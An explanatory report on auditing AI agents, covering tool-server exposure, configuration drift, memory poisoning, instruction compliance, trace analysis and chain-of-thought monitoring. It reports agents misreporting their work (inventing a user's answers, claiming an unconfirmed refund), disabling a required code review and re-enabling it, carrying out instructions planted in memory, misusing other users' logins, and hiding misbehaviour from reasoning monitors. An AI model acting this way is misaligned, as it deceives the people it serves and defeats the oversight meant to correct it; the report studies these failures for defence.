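Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) completed the procedure, 150 (37.5%) failed, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable as packages. Of 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, 16 (67%) completed it. Some of the 150 that failed might start on a second attempt or on a better-prepared machine, and this kind of server makes up only 31% of the registry. Still, a registry entry is weak evidence that a server runs. If the refund agent's configuration lists three servers and one never starts, the agent has fewer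 tools than its snapshot suggests, unless the snapshot came from the running program.

Running servers may differ from their published versions, so *Exposed by Design* tested servers running on the public internet in July 2026. It confirmed 640 servers and examined 414 of them in depth. Of the servers examined in depth, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account.

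A server without OAuth may still require a key or a fixed password, so that figure doesn't show how many servers are open to anyone. In one of the study's four scans, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) allowed anyone to call their tools without a credential. Both figures probably overstate how open internet-facing servers are in general, because the study excluded servers that rejected its messages, and well-protected servers are the most likely to do so.

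Of the 464 servers confirmed in that scan, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Some had probably shut down permanently, while others may have been running on laptops that were switched off. In either case, a security test might describe a server that assessors can no longer reach a few days later.

Faults in MCP software also appear to occur most often in configuration, although the evidence is less direct than it looks. Taraghi and colleagues classified 407 fault reports about MCP functions, assigning 419 labels because some reports described several faults.

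| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration between server and tools | 133 | 31.7% |
| Configuration between server and host application | 120 | 28.6% |
| Server settings and environment | 115 | 27.4% |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.9% |
| General programming | 22 | 5.3% |

The first three categories account for 88% of the labels, but they are broader than their names suggest. The first includes 63 faults in calling or executing tools and 18 in handling their responses, and many of these are ordinary programming errors. Without those 81, the three categories would still account for 68% of the labels. The 407 reports are also only an eighth of the 3,282 bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues started with, and the rest concerned matters such as user interfaces and databases. The study therefore supports only the narrow claim that the setup is the first thing to check when the MCP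 connection itself fails.

### How applications arrange approval

Majeed and colleagues also looked for three kinds of human control in the applications they studied. About 91% logged at least part of their MCP activity, and about 77% had a list where users could enable or disable servers or tools. Only 37.2% had a step that held a tool call until a person approved it, and 20% had neither an approval step nor a list.

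The most common arrangement, in 40% of the applications, was a log and a list of enabled tools, with no approval step. Once someone enables a tool there, it runs whenever the model calls it. The list is the only control that acts before any harm occurs, so an assessor needs an exact copy of it from the date in question.

The study used a language model to classify the code. The researchers later checked its classifications for 30 applications and found that 96.5% were correct, so the overall results are probably sound for open-source software. However, the classifications describe what the code provides, and a user can change how it works with one click. For example, the application 5ire lets users allow a tool once, always or never. After a user chooses "always", 5ire no longer asks for approval to use that tool, although the approval step remains in its code. Two employees with the same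 version of 5ire could therefore have different protection, and an assessor could detect the difference only by checking their saved choices.

### Configuration drift and silent model changes

Configuration drift occurs when a running system gradually departs from its recorded configuration. For example, an engineer raises the refund limit for a busy weekend and forgets to lower it, or a library update changes a default. Each change may be reasonable, but after a few months the system is no longer running the configuration that was assessed.

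Some drift happens outside the company. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without the customer installing anything, and can also change the tool descriptions that the model reads. According to Afsar, the share of registry entries offering only a remote server rose from 43% to 50% between 14 July and 22 August 2026. *Exposed by Design* checked for changes to a server's list of tools by requesting the list, waiting 30 seconds or calling a tool, and requesting it again. That check would miss a change made a week after the customer approved the server. Comparing the list's current fingerprint with the one in the snapshot each time, before the agent runs, would catch a later change to the list, but not a change to the code behind an unchanged description.

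The model can change in the same way. Providers often offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which they can later point to a newer version. Taraghi and colleagues used the dated name `gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14` in their analysis. If the shop's configuration contains only the general name, two identical snapshots of it could refer to different models. The shop could then start refunding different customers without any change in its own files.

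The shop could check for such a change by giving the agent the same set of test emails every week, but it would have to allow for ordinary variation. Zhao and colleagues twice repeated a test in which a model had to find the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs, using the same model and accessing it the same way. The answers differed on nine runs in one case and six in the other. A few changed answers on a test of that size are therefore poor evidence that the provider has replaced the model.

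Software engineers ordinarily deal with drift through configuration management. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts the practice to agents. ACM treats every prompt, model, tool and policy as a separate item with its own version history. Nobody can edit an existing version, so any change creates a new one. A baseline is a fixed set of versions that belong together, and the record of each run can be linked to the configuration behind it. An investigator could then find out which refund limit applied on 2 June, and the change records should show who approved it.

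ACM also records which items depend on which. If the shop changes the refund tool, the system marks the agent that uses it as affected, then anything that depends on the agent. Quessadda-Vial proves that this process always ends and reaches a single result. The proof relies on the fact that the model has a finite number of impact levels and an item's level can only rise as the effects spread.

Quessadda-Vial compared five platforms for running and monitoring agents. All five keep versions of prompts and record runs, but none provides a fixed baseline for the whole configuration or a model of its dependencies. The comparison is not independent, because Quessadda-Vial also proposed ACM, which supplies these missing features. In tests, ACM could represent configurations from three common agent frameworks without losing the information it needs to track changes. This suggests that the records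 are workable, but a company would still have to make sure that every change goes through them.

ACM keeps the intended configuration separate from what happens in a particular run, so an assessor can find drift by comparing the baseline with the running system. If the provider changed the model without changing its name, this comparison would show no difference, and the shop could detect the change only from the agent's behaviour.

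## Prompts, human instructions and memory

The refund agent's snapshot identifies its system prompt by revision number and fingerprint, but the model also receives emails, tool results, notes from memory and any corrections a supervisor makes during a task. Any of these inputs can change what the agent does, so an assessor needs all of them.

### The text the model received

Developers usually write a prompt as a template, with gaps that the scaffold fills for each task:

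```text
You handle refunds for the shop.
Ask a supervisor before refunding more than $200.
Notes on this customer: {memory}
Customer's email: {email}
```

The assembled input is the full text after the scaffold has filled the gaps in the template. Its contents can change without any change to the template. The scaffold might insert a note from memory that this customer's refunds are already approved. Or the email might be so long that the scaffold drops the start of the text, including the rule about the supervisor, to stay within the model's limit.

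An instruction file can be in a software project without being in the model's input. Coding agents offer good evidence of this because many projects publish instruction files for them, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, had to add an import line before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would load AGENTS.md. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents 106 real issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules about AI contributions. When the rule was not in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

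An agent told where to find a project's rules may not read them. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, gave agents the address of each project's policies and told them to look there before starting. The agents tried to look in 29% of runs and obtained any policy text in 13%, partly because the scaffold cut off long tool results. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, agents opened it in 92% of runs on average, but the rate was only 43% for one combination of model and scaffold.

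An assessor should ask for the exact text of each request sent to the model. Rebuilding that text later requires the template, memory, tool results and scaffold code as they were when the request was sent, and a mistake in any of them could add or remove the instruction the assessor is checking for.

### Which instruction prevails

Developers can train models to prioritise some sources over others, usually the system prompt over the user's request, and the user's request over text from tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a car dealership's agent that helps a user research an unrelated question, although its system prompt describes it as a car salesman. The priority also depends on the scaffold labelling each source. If the scaffold pastes the customer's email into the system prompt, as the template above might, the model may treat the email as instructions from the shop.

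A user's request can also override someone else's rule. Yang, He and Zhou included 30 issues from projects that ban AI contributions, and none of the agents declined the work because of the ban. When the researchers then quoted the ban in a file that loads automatically, one agent, running GPT-5.5, declined in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three never declined.

The order of instructions seems to matter less, at least within one file. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Compliance was 67.7% when the instruction was at the top of a 250-line file and 61.8% when it was at the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. McMillan's conclusion that the design rules out effects above about 6 points is too strong, because a 6-point margin around the observed difference extends to about 12 points.

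The evidence is stronger that a contradiction in a second file made no difference. Compliance was 63.7% without it and 64.1% with it. However, the contradicting text was a general ban on comments inside functions, while the target instruction specified one exact comment. A contradiction might have more effect if both instructions were equally specific.

### How often agents follow written rules

The largest study of real projects is *Do They Do as They Are Told?* by Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026). They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 code changes that agents made while those versions applied, and used generated scripts to check each rule. Only 2,053 of the 14,902 extracted instructions could be checked against a real change. For example, "Run the linter" (a program that looks for errors) is a clear instruction, but the finished files don't show whether the agent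 ran it.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied, but they followed 54% of instructions every time and 37% never. Many of these instructions applied to only one or two changes. Among those that applied to at least five, agents still followed 86% either every time or never. An assessor who checks a handful of instructions and finds that agents followed them all has therefore learned little about the rest.

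People reviewed a sample of 94 scripts and judged only 67 correct. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a lower bound, because many scripts report compliance unless they find a violation. But they also found that faulty scripts often turned an example in the instruction into a strict requirement, which would make non-compliance look too high.

Compliance also doesn't show that the instruction had any effect, since the agent might have behaved the same way without it. Dang and colleagues partly separated the effect of instructions from default behaviour by comparing runs in which agents had to find the rules with runs in which the rules were in a local file. They turned 823 rules from 12 projects into checking programs and applied them to 8,000 runs, using four models on two scaffolds. Average compliance ranged from 52% to 64% when the agents had to find the rules, and from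 57% to 71% when the rules were in a local file. On one scaffold, supplying the rules raised compliance with commit conventions from 60% to 87%, but compliance with programming style rules only from 84% to 85%, probably because the models write in the usual style anyway. McMillan avoided the problem by choosing a comment that appeared in none of 1,669 functions when the instruction file was absent.

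Compliance depends heavily on what a rule asks for. Yang, He and Zhou tested four kinds of rule, first with the agents unaided and then with the rule quoted in a loaded file. Finally, they sent each non-compliant agent one message naming the rule it had broken. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
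| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |

The last row is based on only nine or ten runs per agent, but agents complied much less often with the two rules that require them to hold back than with the two that add a task. The refund agent's approval rule also requires it to hold back. However, the refund agent can stop and ask, which may be easier than abandoning the work, so the shop would have to measure its own agent's compliance rate.

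The compliance rate may also vary with the task and its length. In McMillan's sessions, it ranged from 45% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84% when it wrote a button. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady fall, so the finding needs to be replicated. Even so, a rate measured in short tests may not hold in long sessions.

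### Why a check in code is stronger evidence

Suppose the agent's prompt tells it to seek approval for refunds above $200, and it does so 98% of the time. If the shop issues 1,000 such refunds a year, 20 would go out without approval. A check in the code on every payment route would stop all 20.

An assessor can verify a check in the code by reading it, but has to test a rule in the prompt with repeated trials. If 30 trials of a rule against unapproved refunds produced none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11.6%, by the calculation that Yang, He and Zhou apply to their own zero results. The assessor would also need to repeat the trials whenever the model changed. In the same study, the coding program Codex ran a project's required checks in 1 of 25 runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and in 23 of 25 with GPT-5.5, under the same rules.

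*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a scheme for grading released agents from 0 to 7 "stripes". The scheme rates each capability and the strength of its evidence separately, with evidence ranging from documentation to independent testing. A release can earn more than two stripes only if its safety behaviours have appeared in actual runs. The assessment used only code and documentation, so none of the 30 public projects it graded could earn more than two.

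Avoiding delay is rarely a good reason to rely on the prompt alone. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record. The sentence in the prompt is still useful as evidence that the shop wanted approval for large refunds, and assessors can judge what happened against its wording.

### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

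For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One of them began with a question about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI later said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

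The replies alone could not establish this. Many users with unrelated questions received the same off-topic answer, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could also have been a new version of the model or a fault in how Grok retrieved posts. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok said its system prompt contained instructions to accept the narrative as real and to mention it even when a query was unrelated. The article rightly treats this explanation as unreliable, since a model can invent an account of its own instructions.

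xAI's records linked the behaviour to the prompt. They gave the general content of the instruction and the time of the change, which an investigator could compare with the times of the first and last off-topic replies. The explanation came nearly two days after the change, according to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*, and by then the replies had been deleted. An outsider would also want the prompt before and after the change, the assembled input behind one of the replies, and a repeat of the same questions with the old prompt. xAI did not say who had made the change or how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had got around the review process, so the fault was partly in the company's controls.

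xAI promised to publish its system prompts, but a published prompt may not match what the model receives. In July 2025, Grok produced offensive posts after an update unexpectedly brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes. This time xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. The statement that Willison (2025) reproduces lists three, including one telling Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. That line looks harmless, and a reviewer reading the prompt might well have passed over it.

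### Memory and its history

A stored note may date from months before the run it affects. In a typical memory system, the scaffold searches the stored entries before each run and adds to the input any that seem relevant. After the run, the system stores new entries, often using a language model to summarise what happened or merge it with older notes.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a planted instruction through this cycle in five memory systems. They added it to only one tool result, in the first task of a series, and then had an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna carry out the remaining tasks normally. They ran 93 series on each system.

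| Memory system | Series in which the system stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it recalled the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent carried it out | Series with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

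Finding a planted entry in memory therefore doesn't show that it caused a later action. In one run with Graphiti, the store contained the instruction word for word, but the search returned short facts that left it out. The amount of other material in memory also mattered. In another test, with about 50 ordinary conversations stored, the agent using Letta never carried out the instruction in a later task, while the one using Memora did so in 45% of series. Results from tests with an empty memory may not hold for an agent that has been in use for a year.

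A planted entry can also spread. When the agent carries out the instruction, the memory system may store an account of that run that repeats the instruction. In A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that recalled the instruction retrieved at least one of these later entries. Deleting the original entry would leave the later ones in place.

The entry has little effect unless the later task is related to it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that an attack placed a false memory in ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 trials each. In separate tests of the whole sequence, from planting the memory to the harmful action, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, when the later task was related to the memory, and in 0% to 5% when it was not. A planted note about refunds could therefore stay in the shop's memory through months of delivery questions without visible effect.

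Memory can cause harm without an attacker if several people share it. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, put 763 logins from 99 simulated users in one memory store. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the five notes retrieved included another user's login. Agents rarely acted on these logins. One model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the user's own login with somebody else's and presented it as the user's record. Each of seven models then used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15.

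When the notes were written as short accounts of earlier sessions, naming the login's owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Keeping each user's entries in a separate store would prevent the retrieval. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which filtering entries by owner also blocked it.

So and colleagues also found 29 runs in which the agent used another person's account and still passed the official success test. To detect such a case, an assessor needs the retrieved notes, the identity behind each tool call, and the state of the other person's account before and after the run.

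The copy of memory in the refund agent's snapshot would show a note exempting a customer from approval, but an investigator would also need the note's history:

```yaml
entry:        5512, version 2
text:         "Customer 8841's refunds need no approval"
owner:        customer 8841, from the account login
written:      2026-03-11 14:02 UTC, after run 20917
source:       customer's email, second paragraph
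derived_from: entry 5140
recalled_in:  runs 24410 and 26003
```

The source line shows that the exemption came from the customer, not the shop. The system has to take the owner's name from the login, because So and colleagues found that a note with the wrong owner's name brought back much of the misuse. The link to entry 5140 lets the investigator trace a summary back to the text behind it, if the system keeps old and deleted versions. Copies of the memory from before and after run 20917 would show what that run added or rewrote.

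### Unclear instructions and ignored ones

Suppose a supervisor tells the refund agent to "refund her in full", and the agent pays $340 for the coffee machine plus $25 for delivery. The supervisor may have meant only the machine, but the agent's reading is reasonable. If the supervisor had said "refund $340 and not the delivery charge", the same payment would violate a clear instruction. Ezell and colleagues draw a similar contrast between asking for a "concise" summary and asking for a three-sentence summary.

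| Explanation | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The instruction was ambiguous | People who know the job read the same input, without the outcome, and disagree about what to do |
| The instruction never reached the model | The user's message is in the application's log but not in the assembled input |
| The agent departed from a clear instruction | The instruction is in the assembled input before the action, and the tool call contradicts it |
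| The instruction itself was harmful | The action matches the wording, and the edit history or login identifies the author |

Timing matters most for corrections. If a supervisor types "stop" two seconds after the agent makes a payment, the agent has not ignored the instruction. If the message arrived ten seconds before the payment but the scaffold held it until the next run, the scaffold is at fault. An investigator needs to know when the supervisor sent the correction, when it entered the model's input and when the agent made the payment.

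It also matters whether the agent could ask questions. In 38 of McMillan's 150 trials with Claude Opus 4.7, the model asked a question instead of writing code, although the setup provided no one to answer. A developer who gives an agent no way to ask questions is partly responsible when it guesses wrong.

A rule's absence from the input doesn't always explain why an agent broke it. In the study by Yang, He and Zhou, the agent hadn't opened the policy in 242 of the 248 unaided violations, but quoting the ban on AI contributions barely changed the result, so many of those agents would probably have broken it anyway. Repeating a run with the rule added can test whether its absence mattered in a particular case. A user who asked for a banned contribution is also partly at fault, unless they didn't know about the ban either.

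An agent can do harm while following its instructions closely. By xAI's account, Grok did roughly what the altered prompt told it to do in May 2025, so the main fault lay with whoever changed the prompt and with the review that failed to stop it. In the hardest test run by So and colleagues, the memory presented another person's login as the user's own, and they concede that using it was "arguably instruction-following". In that case, an investigator should look first at who designed the memory notes and whether the login's owner was known when the system wrote them.

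## Traces of what the agent did

After using the edit history and the assembled input to establish which instructions the model received, an investigator can use the trace to see what the agent did with them.

### One refund, line by line

In this invented trace, a customer has written to the shop about a broken coffee grinder.

```text
run 26114, 4 June 2026, code 4e1b7c2, system prompt revision 14
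10:02:07  input      email 88120: "Order A-7731 arrived broken. Please refund me."
10:02:09  reasoning  "Look up the order first."
10:02:09  call       find_order(order_id="A-7731")
10:02:10  result     coffee grinder, paid $260, delivered 2 June
10:02:13  reasoning  "Reported in time. Above $200, so a supervisor must approve."
10:02:13  call       issue_refund(order_id="A-7731", amount=260)
10:02:13  check      amount above $200, call paused
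10:06:41  approval   m.ortiz pressed "approve", amount shown $260
10:06:42  sent       request 5f20 to payment service
10:07:12  result     timeout, no reply after 30 seconds
10:07:15  call       draft_reply("We have refunded your $260.")
10:07:16  end
```

The header gives the versions of the code and the prompt. The input line contains only the email, but a full trace would include the whole assembled input.

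The model wrote the two lines of reasoning before its requests. The line at 10:02:13 is good evidence that the model had received the approval rule, but not that anything enforced the rule. The "check" line, which comes from the scaffold, is the evidence of enforcement.

At 10:02:13 the model had only requested a refund, and no money had moved. The scaffold contacted the payment service at 10:06:42, one second after the approval. If it had done so before the approval, the trace would show a violation of the shop's rule. The approval line records the account used to approve the refund and the amount on the screen, but it can't show that the supervisor read the customer's email.

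The payment service then failed to reply. It might have made the refund and lost the connection before confirming, or it might never have received the request. The agent nevertheless drafted a message stating that the shop had refunded the money. Nothing in the trace can settle whether that was true, but the outside systems keep their own records:

```text
payment service  request 5f20: $260 refunded to card at 10:06:44
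order system     A-7731: paid $260, refunded $0
```

The refund went through, so the draft happened to be correct, although the agent had no basis for it. The order system wrongly shows no refund, because the scaffold updates an order only when the payment service confirms a refund, and that confirmation never came. If the customer writes again next week, the agent will find no refund on the order and may request another $260.

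The payment service's record is the best evidence of whether money moved. An assessor can use the request number to match that record to the trace. The agent's message is evidence only of what the agent told the customer.

### Checking the agent's report automatically

A short program can do part of this comparison without a language model. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested one that recalculates a run's stated total from the tool results the agent received. It caught 60% of failed runs, and 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. It raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, a statistical monitor trained on healthy behaviour caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. On 120 later runs, the program with both checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

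The program would probably pass the draft about the coffee grinder, though, because the $260 matches the order lookup and the agent did call the refund tool. The shop would need to add a check that the call had returned a success. The program also relies on the tool results being true, and Dubey acknowledges that catching a plausible but false value requires comparing it with an outside source.

### Predicting failure from a trace

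Zhao and colleagues used CatchBench to test how well automatic methods can recognise a failing run, while it is in progress and after it has finished. They tested the methods on 376 runs from SWE-Gym, in which agents work on software problems, and 660 from tau-bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers. Half of the SWE-Gym runs and 55% of the tau-bench runs had failed.

The methods in the table below use the length of a trace, counted in steps and events, rather than its text. Some also use the links between steps, such as when one step depends on an earlier result.

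The scores are ROC-AUC values. ROC-AUC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | SWE-Gym, first quarter of run | SWE-Gym, whole run | tau-bench, first quarter of run | tau-bench, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, fitted as a straight line | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.626 | 0.616 |
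| The same, plus links between steps | 0.738 | 0.803 | 0.625 | 0.662 |
| Length, fitted as a curve | 0.794 | 0.824 | 0.621 | 0.629 |
| The same, plus links between steps | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.674 |

The links between steps probably improve the score in the first two rows because they make up for a poor model of run length. On finished SWE-Gym runs, adding the links raises the score by 0.147 (calculated before rounding). Failed runs in SWE-Gym tend to be shorter than successful ones, but the straight-line model captures this only crudely because it assumes that each extra step changes the risk by the same amount. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve instead, length alone scored 0.824, and adding the links changed the score by −0.005 (95% interval −0.026 to 0.015).

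A more elaborate method, a neural network designed to detect failures from the pattern of links, averaged 0.824 on SWE-Gym, about the same as run length alone. An assessor offered a failure detector that scores above 0.8 should ask what run length alone would score on the same runs. Flagging short runs may still be a sensible way to choose which ones to read first, but it doesn't show what went wrong in them.

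On tau-bench, the links still added 0.045 to the score with the better control (interval 0.008 to 0.083). But the resulting score is low, and no method reached 0.70, Zhao and colleagues' threshold for a warning, at any stage of the run. The customer-service tasks in tau-bench are the closer match to the refund agent, so the shop shouldn't expect much from this kind of monitoring.

The early-warning scores also overstate how well the methods would work on a live run. A "first quarter" is a quarter of the run's final length, so a first quarter of five steps can be used to infer that the whole run will have about 20. A monitor watching a live run would not know the final length.

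ROC-AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks failed runs above healthy ones, so a good score doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Dubey applied a monitor to 1,882 runs from another project and got a ROC-AUC of 0.745. With the alarm threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught fewer than 5% of the failures.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a run fails, an investigator wants to know which step caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues tested methods for finding that step on 126 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, where people had marked the decisive mistake in each run. The runs averaged about nine steps. The Top-1 score is the share of runs in which a method's first choice was the marked step, and the Top-3 score is the share in which the marked step was among its first three choices.

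| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.119 | 0.346 |
| Position of the step in the run | 0.159 | 0.516 |
| Trained ranker that uses no language model | 0.211 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.452 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, repeated runs | 0.452–0.500 | 0.762–0.794 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models in the main comparison, with 57 of the 126 steps correct. The two later models, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately, still missed about half. Their Top-3 scores are more encouraging, so an investigator could use such a model to choose three steps to read closely, but its first choice is not reliable enough to treat as a finding. The choice of model also matters, since two of the small models did worse than a rule that used only a step's position.

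Some of the errors may be due to the test. To limit input length, Zhao and colleagues cut any step longer than 1,500 characters, which affected 268 of the 1,099 steps and 108 of the 126 runs. The labels also allow only one decisive step per run, even if the agent made several mistakes. In the refund trace, one person might choose the timeout as the point of failure and another might choose the draft that ignored it.

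According to Dubey, the original Who&When study identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the responsible step in only 14.2%. CatchBench leaves out 58 of the 184 Who&When runs, so its higher scores for identifying the step don't directly measure progress.

Two newer datasets use different sources of evidence. Liu and colleagues released Who&When Pro in 2026, with 12,326 traces that contain deliberately planted errors. The traces are drawn from 26 other benchmarks and include images and video. AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, is much smaller. It pairs 170 failed traces, annotated by hand, with a method that diagnoses steps by checking constraints.

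Someone who plants an error in a run knows for certain where it is, but the edit can leave marks that a detector learns to recognise. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier step a later one depended on. A simple rule that looked for traces of the editing found every fault, so they did not count the results as evidence. An assessor therefore needs to check for such traces before treating a high score on planted errors as evidence that a detector can find natural failures.

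### Language models as judges of transcripts

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so researchers increasingly have a language model read them and apply a written set of criteria, or rubric. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, used this method on 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

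The study measured two behaviours. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports. The agent's draft about the coffee grinder would probably qualify, because it left out the timeout. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a review or check without the user's permission.

| Sessions | Behaviour | All cases | Severe cases |
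|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences to count as severe. In one severe case of overselling, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved these as the user's decisions. In a severe case of monitor evasion, a project's main branch required an approving review. The agent turned the requirement off, merged its own work and turned the requirement back on, so configuration snapshots from before and after would not have shown the change.

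The category names suggest more intent than the rubrics require. Overselling need not be deliberate. The 14.7% figure is not a rate of concealment, because monitor evasion includes cases where the agent openly told the user that it had skipped a check and cases where it added a skip option, apparently out of habit.

People were involved at several points, but Transluce doesn't report how often they agreed with the model judge. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from descriptions and examples, and the researchers rewrote them where necessary. They then ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe verdicts and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. In the final set-up, Claude Opus 5 judged each session. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the severe verdicts, making the best case for the agent before deciding whether to overturn them. The researchers reviewed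 disagreements between the two models.

This procedure mainly protects against false accusations of severe misconduct. It doesn't test the less serious verdicts in the same way, though they make up most of the 34.7%. It also does little to find severe cases the judge missed. Transluce found omissions particularly hard to judge, because proving that an agent never launched a required review means checking the whole transcript.

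The rates also depend on whose sessions are in the dataset. One user with detailed review rules accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. A session without such rules can't contain a case. The differences between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions may therefore reflect the users and projects more than the agents.

Two other evaluations measured what a judge missed. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Dubey found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than Transluce's judge, detected 55% of failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms in 5% of healthy cases. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases where corrupted information had entered the agent's input. A single accuracy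 figure can obscure a gap this large, so an assessor should ask for a judge's results by type of failure.

### What reasoning traces reveal and omit

A reasoning trace can show whether an agent overlooked a rule or noticed it and broke it anyway. In one of Transluce's sessions, the user had asked for a particular review process. The agent acknowledged this in its reasoning, wrote "I'm tempted to skip the full ceremony", and then skipped it. An investigator who saw only the agent's actions could not have ruled out that it had missed the instruction.

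But the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the result. Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model influenced by the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model with public weights. It reports that the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An assessor who saw only the answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for an assessor who also saw the reasoning.

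The 12% is probably too low as a measure of unfaithful reasoning, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared reasoning with answers by searching for keywords, and treats those figures only as a rough guide to the size of the gap. It also found large differences between model families, and that models were less open about hints involving social pressure than about hints involving rule-breaking. A customer's email claiming that a manager has approved a refund resembles a social-pressure hint.

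Reasoning can also be useful to a monitor without being an accurate account of how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties: visibility (whether anyone can read the reasoning), faithfulness (whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal computation), localisability (whether researchers can isolate a compact internal cause of a behaviour) and monitorability (whether a monitor can detect the behaviour).

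In tests on three open models, monitors' success did not always match the evidence from the models' internals. In a test on security flaws, measurements inside the models showed that they represented the relevant information and that it influenced their output, but a monitor with access to the correct answer did no better than always choosing the most common verdict. In a test with hints attributed to an authority, a monitor could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals found no compact cause. An assessor therefore can't infer from a monitor's success that the reasoning is faithful, or from evidence about a model's internals that a monitor will work.

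*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also reports, from experiments with school mathematics, that a model may need to write out its working to reach the right answer, yet the working can contain the wrong derivation. The paper also reviews evidence that training can make reasoning less informative. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, penalising a model for bad reasoning led it to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning. In 2026, Haskins and colleagues found that models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their reasoning.

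It therefore matters which model produced the trace and how its developer trained it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report tests of faithfulness but use different methods. Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its frontier safety reports. An outside evaluation by Mayne and colleagues covered 18 frontier models, which suggests a common test is feasible.

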